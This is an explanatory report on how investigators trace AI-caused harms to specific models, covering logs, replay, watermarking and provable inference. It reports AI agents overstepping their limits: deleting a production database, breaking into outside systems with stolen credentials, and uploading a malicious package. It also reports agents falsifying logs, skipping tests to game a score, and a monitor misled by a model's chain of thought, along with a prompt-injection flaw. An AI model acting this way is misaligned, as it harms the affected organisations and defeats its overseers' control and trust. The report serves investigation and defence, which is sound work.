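# Which AI failures would leave clear, attributable evidence and which would not

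## What it takes to trace a harm to an AI model

In AI incident investigations, attribution means showing that a harm came from a particular model's behaviour and why the model behaved that way. Investigators borrow from digital forensics (recovering and preserving evidence from computers), accident investigation and the law of causation. Attribution has become more pressing as companies deploy agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to take actions such as running code or sending requests.

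Some harms are easier to trace to an AI model than others. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, could identify the agent (Cursor), the model behind it (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) and how the agent had got access. Suppose instead that a million people talk to chatbots about a political question over a year, and their opinions move by an average of one point on a scale of a hundred, a shift that no log records. The chatbots may have caused it, but so may the news, or people who were already changing their minds may have gone to a chatbot to talk it through.

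### Five questions

To trace either harm to a model, an investigator has to answer five questions:

1. Did an AI act, or did a person?
2. Which model was it, and which instance (one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own record)?
3. On whose behalf did it act?
4. For what reason did it act?
5. Did the act cause the harm?

Earlier work divided the problem into fewer questions. *Towards AI Forensics* (2020) asked whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping records on groups of agents, distinguishes between what happened, what caused it, and who is accountable. The longer list is useful because an investigator can often answer one question but not the next.

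In early 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python plotting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the account published a 1,100-word attack on the maintainer, who investigated and wrote up the results in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The best evidence that an AI had acted came from public activity data on GitHub, the site where the exchange took place. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, the account published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity at regular intervals, day and night, which is not how people work. It is still unknown which model wrote the attack. The operator, who later came forward anonymously, described switching among models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

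Knowing which model was used would not have identified the operator either, since a popular model has many customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence needed to identify the operator is split between the victim and the vendor that hosts the model. The victim sees the harmful actions and the network traffic that carried them. The vendor's logs tie each call to a customer's account, but when someone outside complains, the vendor has no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the time.

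In other cases the operator is known from the start, but the cause of the harm is not. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial advisory firm that deploys another company's model as an assistant. For weeks the assistant nudges the firm's clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually carries out an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the model's fine-tuning data or corrupted an entry in the document store it consults. An attacker may have planted instructions in text that the assistant read (prompt injection). The provider may have changed the model, or the firm may have put weak checks on the transaction tool. Even a complete record may not show which explanation is right. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, the agent software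 that MJ Rathbun ran on, points out that language models make their choices partly at random. A full reconstruction of the inputs therefore cannot guarantee a unique explanation of what the agent did.

The cause of a model's behavior can also be known when its effect is not. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. This explains why Grok made the remarks but doesn't show whether any reader came to believe them.

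The parties to a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth agree on which system was used and who ran it, but dispute whether its output determined any coverage decisions. Families of deceased patients allege that the algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that physicians had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) summarizes the company's reply that the tool served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

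### Detection and attribution

Before anyone can trace a harm to an AI model, someone has to notice that something is wrong. Climate scientists call this step detection and have long distinguished it from attribution. ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, which reproduces the wording of the UN's climate panel, defines detection as showing that a change has happened, without necessarily explaining why. Attribution means finding out what caused the change. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Climate change detection* includes testing competing hypotheses as part of attribution.

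In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent, but the attack traffic offered no standard way to tell whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the intrusion was attributed only when the two investigations were connected.

Nobody had to look for the harm at PocketOS, because some rental firms could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars. But someone could detect a one-point drift in opinion only if they had been running the same survey since before chatbots arrived.

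### Five failures

Researchers worry about misalignment, in which a model's aims or dispositions differ from what its developer or user intends, and about the possible effects of people relying too widely on AI systems. Five of the failures they have proposed would require very different investigations.

- Reward hacking is earning a high score, in training or on a task, in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. One agent under evaluation at OpenAI, for example, planned to skip the unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) that it was supposed to make the program pass.
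- Sabotage is deliberate damage by a model to the work or systems of the people it serves. It can be open, as when a model deletes files, or it can look like an ordinary error, such as a bug in a long program.
- Collusion is unauthorised cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people who deployed them. A model whose job is to check another model's work might, for instance, pass work that it knows to be bad.
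- Subtle persuasion is slight, repeated pressure by a model on what its users believe or want. Any one conversation can look unobjectionable, and the effect may show only across many people.
- Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control over institutions such as the economy or the state, as people hand one task after another to AI systems. Each handover may be voluntary and sensible, and no model need intend the result.

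Several of these failures are defined partly by why the model acted. A bug is sabotage only if the model inserted it on purpose. Otherwise it is a mistake, meaning harm that a model causes without realising it.

### How much a clue is worth

Investigators cannot observe a model's reasons directly. They have clues, and the worth of a clue depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives its effect:

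odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent has left a serious security fault in a program, and one in 1,000 such faults is deliberate. The odds that this one is deliberate start at 1 to 999. An investigator then finds that the fault is in the one file that no reviewer was due to read, and judges this ten times as likely if the fault was deliberate as if it was an accident. This evidence raises the odds to 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%, so the fault is still almost certainly an accident.

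Much stronger evidence might come from the transcript, the stored record of an instance's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. If the transcript shows the model planning the fault and working out how to hide it, the investigator might judge that such a passage is 10,000 times more likely if the model intended the fault than if it didn't. The odds of intent are then 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%, so the model would not have intended the fault in about one such case in eleven. Evidence only 1,000 times more likely under intent would bring the odds to about even.

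The probability that a fault was deliberate depends on what share of faults are deliberate, which is hard to establish. Suppose a clue has a ratio of ten, meaning it is ten times as likely to appear with a deliberate fault as with an accidental one. It would raise the probability to about 9% if one fault in 100 were deliberate, but only to about 1% if one in 1,000 were. The ratios of several clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. Two independent clues with ratios of 100 each have a combined ratio of 10,000, but ten suspicious sentences from one passage of reasoning may be little stronger as evidence than the first sentence alone.

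A clue that helps answer one question may not help with another. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of unbroken activity are much more likely if software was at work than if a person was. But they are about equally likely whether or not the operator ordered the attack, because an agent can run nonstop in either case. The maintainer's final estimates reflect this: a 5% chance that a human wrote the piece, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 75% that the agent produced it without instruction.

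The PocketOS agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An agent asked to account for a disaster will probably apologise whether it acted by mistake or on purpose, so the apology does little to show which happened. The entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes the deletion as a mistake. That is very probably right, but the main reason to think so is that mistakes are far more common than sabotage.

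### But-for causes and baselines

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The PocketOS agent's call to the cloud provider, Railway, clearly meets this test, but so do several other things. The agent had found the access token, a digital key, in a file unrelated to its task, and Railway deleted the database without asking for confirmation. The database would probably have survived if the agent had not found the token or if Railway had required confirmation. The deletion would have mattered much less if the backups had been stored further from the main database.

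A harm can have many but-for causes, and the law does not hold everyone behind one of them liable. An entry on causation on legal philosopher John Gardner's website, John Gardner at Home, describes two stages: courts first use counterfactuals to identify causal contributions, then limit responsibility using a range of techniques called "proximate cause". The but-for test also fails when several agents each did enough to cause the harm alone, which can happen when they collude.

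Even in the PocketOS case, it took time to establish how much harm was done. Crane at first described rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later said it had restored the data, while the OECD entry records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

To show that a harm would not have happened without an AI's behaviour, an investigator needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened, or how often, without that behaviour. For a deleted database the baseline needs no study, because databases and their backups do not disappear in nine seconds on their own. Opinions change all the time, so measuring a chatbot's effect on them requires a comparison group. Suppose that 30,000 of the million chatbot users switched sides on a policy during the year, and that 28,000 did so in a similar million who used no chatbot. The chatbots then account for a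 net difference of 2,000 people, but the comparison does not identify which of the 30,000 would otherwise have kept their original view.

The IPCC (2007) similarly noted that detecting a change in the climate and attributing it to a cause both require knowing how much the climate varies on its own. It added that different influences can produce similar patterns, and that studies can attribute recent warming to greenhouse gases more reliably when they explicitly account for other influences, such as the sun. A study of chatbots' effect on people's opinions would likewise have to account for news coverage and election campaigns.

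Courts meet this problem in cases about toxic substances. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, says that disease, unlike traumatic injury, often raises difficult questions of factual causation. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that the law divides proof of causation into two parts. General causation means that the exposure can cause the injury at all, and specific causation means that it caused this plaintiff's injury. Studies of groups can establish the first, and how far they can also establish the second matters for harms from AI persuasion as much as for harms from toxic substances.

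### What makes a failure traceable

A harm is easier to trace if it is a discrete event, because its timing shows where to start searching the logs. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that by then held more than 1,200 incidents, and counted a case as AI harm only if the harm was directly linked to a system's behaviour. Hoffmann notes that many harms do not fit such a database because they never happen at a particular moment. Examples include the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

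A harm is also easier to trace when someone other than the agent holds the record. The usual difficulty, according to *HANSARD*, is that "the record is produced by the suspects". In the MJ Rathbun case, the activity data came from GitHub rather than from the agent or its operator. But the file of personality instructions that supposedly explained the agent's temper came from the operator and the agent, and the maintainer acknowledged that it might be invented. Public reports seldom fill such gaps. According to Ezell and colleagues, incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers.

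When there is no record, or none that an investigator can get, a distinctive signature narrows down the possible sources. Outside observers generally cannot tell which model is inside a system that did harm, as Hoffmann points out, so even small regularities are useful. The maintainer noticed that MJ Rathbun's posts used plain apostrophes, while the operator's statement used the curly ones that a word processor inserts. This suggested that the statement had a different author, but it could not identify that author.

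The baseline rate of a harm is easiest to establish when the harm hardly ever happens without an AI, or when someone was already counting cases before the AI was in use.

Finally, a harm is harder to trace when several causes contributed to it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into faults in the system (such as in its training data), conditions in its surroundings (such as a malicious web page), and errors in the agent's own reading or decisions. One incident can involve all three. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company had the model, its own training records and every reason to find the fault, but it could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

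## Activity logs, who holds them and when they fail

During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The model was supposed to break into a fictional company inside a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and that 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, downloaded and ran it. The package's hidden code sent out the security company's credentials, and the model used them to access more of the company's infrastructure.

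### One upload, several records

Anthropic held the transcript, which shows the model failing to get a phone number, finding an email provider that didn't require one, and opening a PyPI account. Early in the transcript, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". No other record contains the model's reasoning or is better evidence of which instance acted.

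But a transcript records only the model's inputs and outputs. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the transcript of another break-in from the same series of tests. The monitor flagged the model's remarks about the harm it had done, but none of its tool calls or their results. Anthropic suggests this is because the harm is hard to see from the transcript alone.

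Whoever runs the agent's environment holds a second record. Here that was Irregular, the company that built the test. In ordinary commercial use it is the deployer, the business using the agent. The model only requests a tool call, and the deployer's software runs or blocks it, so the deployer's log can show whether a command ran, with what permissions, and what it returned.

Network and cloud logs record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed between them. They can supply details that a transcript leaves out. If a model writes one script that contacts thousands of machines, for example, the transcript may hold only the script and a short summary of its output. In another of the 2026 incidents, a Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Network logs might also have revealed much earlier that the test environment was online. Anthropic acknowledges that it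 and Irregular could both have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

Outsiders held the remaining records. PyPI could see a new account and its uploads, and its security systems removed the package automatically. But PyPI couldn't tell from this that Claude was responsible, because a person with a disposable email address could have made the same uploads. The security company's logs would show its scanner sending data out and someone then logging in with valid credentials. An investigator has to match details across these records, such as the package's name, the email address and the times, to connect the events to Claude. Anthropic sent PyPI's staff such details after it found the incident.

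### What public reports leave out

The list of records that an investigator needs depends on what might have gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues list several possibilities under each of their three types of cause:

- System factors are present wherever the agent is used. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls.
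- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

They illustrate cognitive errors with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook an existing part of the program (observation) or fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding). It might also build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision), or leave out the code that handles errors (action).

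The framework then matches these causes to three categories of data.

| Data | Examples | Causes it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages the agent read, reasoning, actions, timestamps | All three types. Reasoning and actions are the main evidence of cognitive errors |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, model version, settings, access to the model itself | Mainly system factors. Settings and access also allow investigators to rerun the agent, which helps with all three |
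| Tool information | Tool version, permissions, error messages, state before and after use | Contextual factors |

Public incident databases lack all three categories, including the chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the consequences with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would leak confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories show that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model misidentified them as a request from its user or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults would probably need different fixes, and telling them apart would require the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning.

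### Making a log hard to alter

Even a full log is weak evidence if someone could have changed it. A common protection is to chain the entries together with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is infeasible in practice. The procedure works as follows:

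1. The logging software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. When it writes the second entry, it joins the first hash to the new text and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that hash number *n* = H(hash number *n* − 1, entry *n*), where H is the hash function.
4. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to someone outside the organisation, such as an auditor.
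5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the result with the copy received earlier.

If someone edits entry 40 in a log of 1,000, hash 40 and the 960 hashes after it change. A person who controls the whole log could quickly recompute them all, and the chain would look intact again. The auditor's copy of the hash, held outside the log, exposes the change. If it matches, the entries up to that point are the same, and in the same order, as when the auditor received it. Someone could still rewrite or delete entries added since then without this check detecting it.

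Hashing cannot show that a log entry was true when it was written. If an agent writes "all tests passed" when half of them failed, the hash chain preserves the false statement. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI's agents falsified log entries in 2026. The chain also cannot show that a log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the sequence.

Both problems are smaller if the agent neither writes the log nor can change it. The scaffolding can record each command and its actual result, and send them to a separate machine that the agent has no password for. At PocketOS, a log stored with the database would have disappeared along with the backups. Anthropic reports that Claude did not try to conceal evidence in any of its incidents, so those cases provide little evidence of how well the records would have survived an agent that did.

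Comparing two separately captured records can also show whether one is incomplete. If the scaffolding recorded 200 web requests and the network log has 203, someone has to explain the other three. They may be harmless background traffic, but neither log alone would have shown the discrepancy.

### Running the agent again

An investigator may want to rerun the agent from shortly before the harmful act. According to Ezell and colleagues, this requires the complete inputs, the exact model version, the scaffolding and the settings, including the random seed (the number the software uses to generate its random choices). The investigator also needs the files the agent was working on and the result of every tool call, because websites and databases change. Anyone who replayed the Mythos 5 run against the live PyPI registry, for example, would no longer find the package there. Stored results solve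 this only while the model repeats its original calls. If it makes a new call, the investigator has to simulate the result.

Even with everything saved, a model may act differently when it is rerun. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

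Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software take the most probable token every time. The outputs can still differ, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. On an ordinary computer, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 equals 0.1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds a number that large. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and everything after that token may change as well.

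Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The method is slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

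A long agent run is hard to reproduce exactly because every step has to come out the same. If each of 500 steps had a 99% chance of matching the original, the whole run would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of matching. Exact replay is realistic mainly when the provider was already using batch-independent calculations at the time of the incident. Otherwise, the investigator would also have to recreate the other customers' traffic.

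Exact replay, where possible, can test whether a transcript is genuine, which a hash chain cannot do. If rerunning the model on the stored inputs reproduces the stored output word for word, the output very probably came from that model. Replay cannot verify the tool results among those inputs, which someone could have invented.

### Records that nobody kept

Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a deleted database, because people notice the loss at once. But if an agent slipped a security flaw into a program and someone exploited it four months later, the provider's record would be gone unless the provider had already detected a violation.

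OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered approved customers "zero data retention" contracts, under which the provider by default stores no inputs or outputs. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can get such contracts, which would at least make misuse less likely. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Monitoring can catch some abuses as they happen, but if it misses one, an investigator who arrives a month later will have to depend on the customer's own logs.

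Providers have good reasons to delete transcripts, which can contain medical questions, trade secrets and other people's names. Privacy law or a confidentiality agreement may also forbid providers to keep or share them. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it if an investigation begins. They would also allow longer storage for agents doing riskier work, such as making financial decisions or purchases. This seems a sensible compromise, but someone must guess in advance which uses are risky.

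When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, there may be no provider to ask for logs, and the operator can switch off logging or delete the logs afterwards. Investigators then have to rely on evidence held by others, such as network logs and the victim's records. An operator who spreads the work across several providers, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did, leaves each provider with a record of only part of it.

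Replay also becomes impossible if the model is gone. Providers regularly withdraw old models, and outsiders then cannot rerun them even with a perfect transcript. Anyone who saved a copy of an open-weight model can still run it. Unreleased versions are the most at risk, because only the developer ever had them. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports the answers the model gave when questioned afterwards, so Anthropic had evidently kept a copy.

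### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for "high-risk" systems, but in 2026 the EU postponed these rules. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products.

Article 12, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. The article specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention a model's reasoning, so a log might satisfy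 it and still do little to help establish why an agent acted.

Article 19, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. A system on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August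 2030. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would usually fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

### Records that nobody read

Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents all along but did not begin searching them until 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500.

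That search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose its findings quickly, so it used AI agents to look for relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a batch. The company found the batch in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One transcript showed that in January the early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's system. According to SecurityWeek, the model gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The transcript had been kept for about seven months, longer than the minimum retention period that the AI Act will require.

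Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that catches 70% would have about a 24% chance. A model's chain of thought can also mislead automated reviewers. When Anthropic tried another of its monitors on the PyPI run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought kept describing the environment as a simulation. With the chain of thought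 removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search as one that "almost no other developer could run", and points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. The victims were unlikely to alert Anthropic. By 30 July it had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

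## Identifying a model from its outputs and actions

An investigator outside the provider usually starts with much less than Anthropic had. The maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked had a blog post, some rejected code and a public record of the account's activity. Other victims may have only a suspicious program or a list of network connections. Whether such evidence is enough to identify a model depends largely on what the provider did beforehand, such as marking the text or signing the file. If the provider did nothing, the investigator can look for patterns typical of a particular model, or try to test the agent while it is still running.

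### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but a detector with the secret key can measure it. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes an influential design from 2023. Before each token, the software uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens more likely. A detector checks whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

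Some newer designs leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on one such method, Gumbel-max, and note that Google's Gemini uses another, SynthID. Gumbel-max works as follows:

1. The model computes the probability *p* of each possible next token, as usual.
2. The software combines the secret key, the last few tokens and each candidate token to get a number *R* between 0 and 1 for that candidate. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random.
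3. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of *R*^(1/*p*).

Suppose "large" has a probability of 0.9 and an *R* of 0.5, while "huge" has a probability of 0.1 and an *R* of 0.9. The values are 0.5^(1/0.9) = 0.46 and 0.9^(1/0.1) = 0.35, so the software picks "large". Over many different keys it would pick "large" 90% of the time, just as it would without a watermark. When two words are about equally probable, the software picks the one with the higher *R*. Watermarked text therefore contains more tokens with a high *R* than other text.

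The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes *R* for each token in the text and adds up a score:

*S* = −Σ ln(1 − *R*)

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average, so 400 tokens score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. If a watermarked model chose between two equally likely words every time, each token would add 1.5 on average, and the expected score would be 600, ten standard deviations above chance. But if only one token in ten offered such a choice and the rest were certain, the expected score would be 420, and about one unmarked text in six scores at least that high. This makes it hard to watermark computer code and standard phrases, where the model has few choices.

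Light editing removes only part of the evidence. If *R* depends on the previous three tokens, replacing one token spoils the evidence from that token and the next three. Replacing every twentieth token would spoil a fifth of the evidence and lower the expected score from 600 to 560, which is still eight standard deviations above chance. Sander and colleagues could also find marked passages inside longer documents when those passages made up only a tenth of the text.

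Paraphrasing reduces detection much more. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. After a different model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector recognised 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from another. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts paraphrased in the same way.

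By these figures, a match is still good evidence, because it is at least 30 times as likely for the first model's texts as for texts it did not write. A failure to match is only weak evidence that the model did not write a text. It is about two-thirds as likely for a marked text as for one the model did not write, so it reduces the odds that the model wrote the text by only about a third.

Schäfer and colleagues try to make the watermark survive rewriting by tying it to meaning, so that a synonym carries a similar signal to the word it replaces. Their method had the highest detection rates after translation among those they compared. But *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents another watermark, states that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most token-level watermarks, including its own.

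### Signed files and marked images

For images, audio and video, a provider can attach a signed record of where the file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. The software that makes a file records how it made it, adds a hash of the contents and signs the record with a private key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that names the signer. If both checks succeed, the named signer signed the record for this exact file.

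False matches are much less of a problem with signed credentials than with watermarks, since a forger would need the signer's private key. But credentials are easy to lose. Screenshots and text copied into an email don't include them, and some websites remove them from uploaded files. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence that a file did not come from an AI. A valid credential shows who signed the description of the file, but the description could still be false.

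A watermark in an image's pixels can survive changes that remove a credential. *SynthID-Image* (2025), about Google's image watermark, reports that the detector recognised more than 99% of marked images under the harshest edits tested, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%. An image can hold a much larger hidden signal than a few paragraphs of text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be as robust as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are among the exceptions. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a later deadline for systems already on the market. Separate provisions require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them.

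These rules mainly help establish whether an AI was involved. A bare "AI-generated" mark can satisfy Article 50 without identifying the model or the customer. The marking duty applies to content, so it would not have covered the command that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Recognising a model's style

If the provider left no mark, an investigator can look for habits in the writing. The usual method is to train a classifier on many texts from each candidate model, then use it to estimate the probability that each candidate wrote the unknown text. This needs no help from the provider, and it works best when the text is long and certain to have come from one of the candidates. If a sixth model wrote the text, a classifier trained on five others may give a high probability to whichever of the five writes most similarly.

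A model's style also depends on its instructions. If MJ Rathbun's personality file was genuine, for instance, the agent's posts may have differed from the same model's ordinary prose. Code is even harder to attribute to a model than prose, because programming languages allow less variety and many teams run software that standardises the formatting.

If the agent is still answering messages, the investigator may be able to question it. Chocron and colleagues describe research on model fingerprinting, which includes identifying a model from its responses to chosen questions. Questioning cannot help identify the author of a text once that author has stopped replying.

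Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when investigators use it to search a large collection. Suppose it catches 97% of a model's texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. Someone runs it on a million documents, of which 1% came from the model:

- Of the model's 10,000 documents, the classifier flags 9,700.
- Of the other 990,000, it flags 9,900.

About half of the flagged documents, 9,700 of 19,600, came from the model. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 990 false alarms, and about 91% of the flags would be right.

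The same classifier is more useful on a text that other evidence already links to the model. If that evidence made it 50% likely that the model wrote the text, a match would raise the probability to 99%, because a match is 97 times as likely for the model's texts as for others. But this assumes that the 1% false-alarm rate holds for the kind of text in question. A rate measured on news articles might be wrong for bug reports.

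### Altered and copied models

Open-weight models are hard to watermark because the software usually adds the mark at the step where it picks each token. Schäfer and colleagues note that someone running the model locally can typically turn this off. Even identifying such a model with certainty would do little to narrow down who used it.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) can change the writing patterns that a style classifier relies on. For instance, a model fine-tuned on a company's customer emails may write more like the company's staff than like the original model.

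Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, can make the two models look alike. Sander and colleagues found that their watermark carries over to the student, which helps a provider detect that someone has copied its model. But it also means that either the original model or a student of it may have written text that matches the watermark.

### Proving which weights produced a reply

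Cryptography can give much stronger evidence than style, if the provider cooperates. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a response. One reason for building it is that users often reach a model through a routing service, which could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes how it works:

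1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Preparing it takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
2. For each request, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced the output.
3. The user checks the proof against the commitment. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can keep them secret.

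Proving which model produced an output now takes much less time. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) described existing proof systems as prohibitively slow, at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Anthropic has since tested its FlashProve system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100, a data-centre chip, when it handles 24 requests together.

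Provable inference still takes a lot of computation for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Each proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest that FlashProve accepts, is almost 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to verify the protocol's security properties, but this does not guarantee that the software matches the protocol exactly.

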